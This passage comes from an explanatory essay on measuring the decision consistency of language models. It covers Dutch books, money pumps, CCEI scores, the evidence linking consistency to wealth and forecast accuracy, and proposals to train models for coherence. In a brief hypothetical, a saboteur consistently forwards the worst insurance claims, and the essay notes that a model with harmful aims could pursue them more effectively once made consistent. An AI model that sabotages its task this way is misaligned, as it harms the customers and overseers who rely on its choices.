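Part of the gap could be filled with existing data. In Wang and colleagues' risk task, both accounts have a 50% chance of paying, so anyone with the data could rescore the choices with the expected utility measures for known probabilities. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had perfect CCEIs, but they may still have sometimes put more into the account that offered the worse rate, as many people with a perfect CCEI do. The full test needs new data, preferably with three securities and at least two states whose probabilities the model has to judge for itself.

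### Models that choose for other people

When a model shops or books travel for someone, the customer's utilities are the ones that matter. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge these utilities consistently. Six models read a person's description of what they wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The researchers then asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive to the person as another.

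Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $200 for room X, which costs $150, and up to $260 for room Y, which costs $180. The customer would then gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the two rooms were equally good deals. If the model says $5 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise before that point, its judgments conflict. If Y's price rose to $200, a booking system that used the maximum prices would still choose Y, while one that used the direct answer would choose X.

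Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this sort, mainly between the two kinds of question. The researchers compared averages over repeated answers and allowed for the remaining noise, so random error doesn't explain the disagreements. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price, which is reasonable for a $30 difference between hotel rooms but less so for an apartment that takes up half of someone's income. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what the customer wants. One kind of question might be quite accurate, but finding out would require a comparison with the customer's own choices.

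These studies give a developer reason to trust a reasoning model's consistency in one kind of task, where the problem states the probabilities and the payoffs are sums of money. Even there, a consistent model may have the wrong attitude to risk, since a model that maximizes expected value is a poor agent for a customer who can't afford a loss. Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can change this default by training an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance.

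Where the odds are unknown or the outcomes don't come with prices, a model's consistency varies with how the question is put, the surrounding task and whether the model reasons first, so the evidence doesn't support treating it as a fixed property of the model. A score from someone else's experiment is weak evidence about a booking assistant that uses the same model. A developer should therefore test the whole product with the prompts, context and types of question it will have when customers use it, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

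## What a high consistency score says about the quality of decisions

The traditional argument for consistency is that an inconsistent agent can make choices that together guarantee a loss of money. This is mathematically correct, but an agent can avoid such losses and still make terrible decisions. Evidence is mixed on whether consistent agents tend to be richer or more accurate.

### Dutch books and money pumps

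Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and treats both numbers as fair prices. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If the agent had given each outcome a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for $0.80 and collected $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

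The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when a single probability distribution could produce them all. Such a set is called coherent.

The dollar loss is a poor measure of incoherence because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, the bettor can make it as large as he likes by raising the stakes. The sure-loss measure, L, is therefore the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to 1. In the example, the bettor sells half a ticket on each event, collects $0.60 and pays out $0.50, so L = 0.10.

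Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that L is also the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Here, moving both probabilities by 0.10, to 0.5, removes the contradiction, and no smaller change would. In one of their real cases, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who staked a third of a unit on each of the three events could guarantee a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. A linear program can find L for many events at once.

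Probabilities that change over time can also produce a sure loss. Suppose an agent gives rain on Saturday a 50% chance today but knows that tomorrow it will say either 60% or 70%. A bettor can buy a ticket from it today for $0.50 that pays $1 if it rains, then sell the ticket back tomorrow for at least $0.60. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) defines a sure-loss measure for this case, which is zero exactly when today's probabilities equal the average of the probabilities the agent expects to give later.

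A money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. Starting with C, it pays $1 for B, another $1 for A, and a third to get C back. It has lost $3, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

An SEU maximizer is safe from both tricks, but so are some agents that violate SEU. For example, someone who thinks the chance of drawing black from Ellsberg's urn is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 might pay at most $0.20 for a bet that pays $1 on black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than $0.50. If they price every bet this cautiously, nobody can make a guaranteed profit from them, even though no single probability explains their prices.

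### Refusing the bets

An agent who thinks rain is 60% likely can also refuse to bet on it. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) considers six ways of linking beliefs to bets and argues that none of them makes the Dutch book argument work. On the strictest, someone who refuses the bet doesn't really hold the belief. On a weaker one, the belief is a reason to bet, but other reasons can outweigh it.

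The argument also requires that an agent that should pay $0.60 for each ticket should pay $1.20 for the pair. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this the Package Principle. An agent that notices the pair is worth exactly $1 can refuse to pay $1.20 for it.

A more practical objection is that few people ever meet an exploiter. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed a real person repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices. They also looked at 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which someone chooses ticket A over ticket B but puts a higher price on B. If the person prices A at $3 and B at $5, and will buy or sell at those prices, a trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer with no ticket.

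Only four of the articles tested whether people lost money through such reversals, and they mostly learned to avoid the losses. In one experiment, the reversal rate fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another, only 2 of 54 people still made reversals after three rounds. In a third, people made them as often as before but lost 39% less on each. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence for losses doesn't show that there are none, since researchers may have thought them too obvious to test.

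These experiments also support a reply to the objection. The reversals did cost people money at first, and most people changed their answers once they saw the cost, which suggests that they regarded the reversals as mistakes. The evidence from people is also less reassuring about software that buys and sells. A language model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can make the same bad trade thousands of times without learning from it, and a trader can practice on a copy of it first.

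Another reply doesn't need an exploiter. If forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain are scored by their squared errors, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better in either case. Any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that is sure to score better. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) bases its measure of inconsistency on the same idea, using a logarithmic score.

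I think this is the best argument for coherence, but it compares a set of forecasts only with a version of them adjusted to be coherent. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to dry weather is coherent, but if it stays dry, their total error is 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent forecaster.

### Consistency and household wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that people whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19% more household wealth. In the experiment, as described in the 2013 working paper, 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands each divided points between two accounts on 25 different budget lines. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid, and the researchers paid real money for one randomly chosen round. The average CCEI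 was 0.881.

The main wealth analysis covered 517 households in which the person who managed the finances had taken part and was at least 35. After controlling for age, current income, education, occupation and family structure, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. A rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.017 gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 33%, so the size of the association is quite uncertain.

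Choi and colleagues then added controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan, which barely changed the estimate. Controlling for scores on a three-question test of reflective thinking lowered it somewhat, so general thinking skills may explain part of the link. Dutch tax law favors home ownership, and people whose CCEI was one standard deviation higher were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home.

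The link between consistency and wealth doesn't show that making people more consistent would make them richer, since someone who takes care over an online task may also take care over their savings. Because the participants knew the odds, the study provides little evidence about the accuracy of their beliefs. It also isn't a test of SEU. A stricter score, which also fell when people ignored better odds, had no detectable link with wealth after the researchers controlled for the CCEI, although that estimate was imprecise.

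However, in at least one experiment, people who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after controlling for attitudes to risk. Arkes and colleagues cite this 2011 study by Berg, Eckel and Johnson, which had more than 800 participants.

### Consistency and accurate forecasts

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave tests of coherence to "superforecasters", people already known for unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

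Evidence that accurate people tend to be coherent does not show that coherent people tend to be accurate. Suppose that one forecaster in 50 is exceptionally accurate, and that 80% of those forecasters and 40% of the rest pass a coherence test. Of every 1,000 forecasters, 16 exceptional ones and 392 others would pass, so a forecaster who passes has only about a 4% chance of being exceptional.

According to Mellers and colleagues, most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. But some found that giving coherent people more weight improved a group's combined forecast by over 30% compared with a simple average. A weak signal about each person can be useful when an assessor combines many people's forecasts.

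Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between the consistency and the accuracy of the academics' beliefs was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also didn't explain whether they had taken the test, so a score for beliefs can be a poor guide to choices.

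For language models, the link depends on the kind of consistency. Paleka and colleagues compared models' violations of ten logical rules with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent models forecast better:

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
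| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first rule requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both A and B. This rule is harder to satisfy by habit than the negation rule. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation rule but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

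The sample of models was small, and better models may simply be better at both tasks. Models' error rates on a test of general knowledge correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only a little below the correlations for the combined rules.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in 15 more recent models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91.

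The differences in accuracy were small, however, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns follow a normal distribution, a forecaster who gives the same sensible probabilities for every stock on every day will score about 0.205. The ranking may therefore mostly reflect how well each model's probabilities match the usual spread of returns, rather than skill at predicting particular stocks. Some models' training data also extended past the test dates, and a model that reproduced outcomes from its training data would look both accurate and coherent.

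All these forecasting studies of language models measure stated probabilities, so they don't show whether a model would choose well. Yamin and colleagues' diagnostic tests showed that a model may not act on the probabilities it states. Even a model that does act on them may assign high utility to the wrong outcomes.

### Perfect scores for bad agents

Arkes and colleagues give an example of beliefs that are coherent but badly wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, with a sure loss of 0.0045, but is far closer to the truth. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the first, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment led to about 330,000 deaths.

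An agent can also pursue harmful aims consistently. Suppose a saboteur in Helzner's insurance task tries to forward the claim least likely to deserve investigation. If the saboteur does this as reliably as an honest analyst picks the best claim, the two can have the same α. Helzner's model assumes that agreement between the investigators is good, so it would fit the saboteur's choices by reversing the saboteur's beliefs.

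An agent can score well on consistency without having beliefs or aims. A travel assistant that always books the cheapest flight never contradicts itself, because it ranks every flight by price, but it will book a 30-hour journey with three stops to save a customer $5.

Better test problems can reveal some rules of this kind. Someone who always puts every point in the same account gets a CCEI of 1. To detect this rule, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, which lowered the average score across all participants from 0.881 to 0.733. Always putting everything in the cheaper account still passes this stricter test, because it maximizes expected winnings when the odds are equal, but someone who can't afford to end up with nothing should avoid that rule.

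### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using violations as a training penalty. A developer would generate betting questions or budget problems, collect the model's answers, measure their inconsistency (with L, 1 − CCEI or 1 − E), and adjust the model to reduce it. Nobody has to supply correct answers, so the developer can generate as many problems as needed. A second model could also search for problems that expose contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch books with limited stakes as a training objective.

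There is some reason to expect this to work. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss fell almost to zero. The model could already give coherent answers when the prompt included all the related questions, and training might teach it to account for the others when the prompt includes only one.

It is much less clear whether its answers would also become more accurate. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues tried the reverse, adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted rules, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Paleka and colleagues changed the model's answers and not the model itself, so this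 isn't a direct test of Andrews's proposal, but it shows that a developer can improve consistency without improving accuracy.

The penalty doesn't indicate which of a model's conflicting answers should change. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.4. The penalty falls to zero if the answers become 0.9 and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 0.9. If the event is almost certain, the last pair is much worse than the original answers. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as always answering 50% or dividing every budget equally. And if it has harmful aims, greater consistency could make it better at pursuing them. Andrews says that coherence isn't enough for good behavior and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

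After such training, a low sure loss would still mean that the model's answers to those questions were coherent, but it would be weaker evidence of anything else. Suppose someone taught all the Dutch participants to divide their points equally. Every CCEI would rise to 1, but nobody would be richer, and the score would no longer help predict wealth. Paleka and colleagues warn of the same problem for forecasts and suggest having an adversary choose the checks. An assessor should also use kinds of problems absent from training and check whether the more consistent models are still the more accurate ones.

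### What to report with the score

Assessors should report a consistency score with at least one measure that a consistent but bad agent would fail. For beliefs, that could be accuracy on events whose outcomes are known. For aims, it could be agreement with the customer's own choices, or with an expert answer key if a credible one exists. Assessors should also report how a trivial rule scores on the same problems, and whether the developer trained the model on similar ones.

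Suppose an assessor compares two travel assistants, neither of them trained for consistency, and gets these results:

| Measure | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Always the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of choices that one set of beliefs and utilities explains | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with the customer's own choices | 58% | 86% | 55% |
| Brier score for predicting delays (always stating the average rate scores 0.16) | 0.19 | 0.13 | No forecasts |

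The trivial rule scores highest on consistency, and Assistant 1 comes second. But Assistant 1 agrees with the customer hardly more often than the trivial rule, and its forecasts are worse than always predicting the average rate of delays. The customer should choose Assistant 2, and its developer should start by examining the 7% of choices that are inconsistent with the rest.
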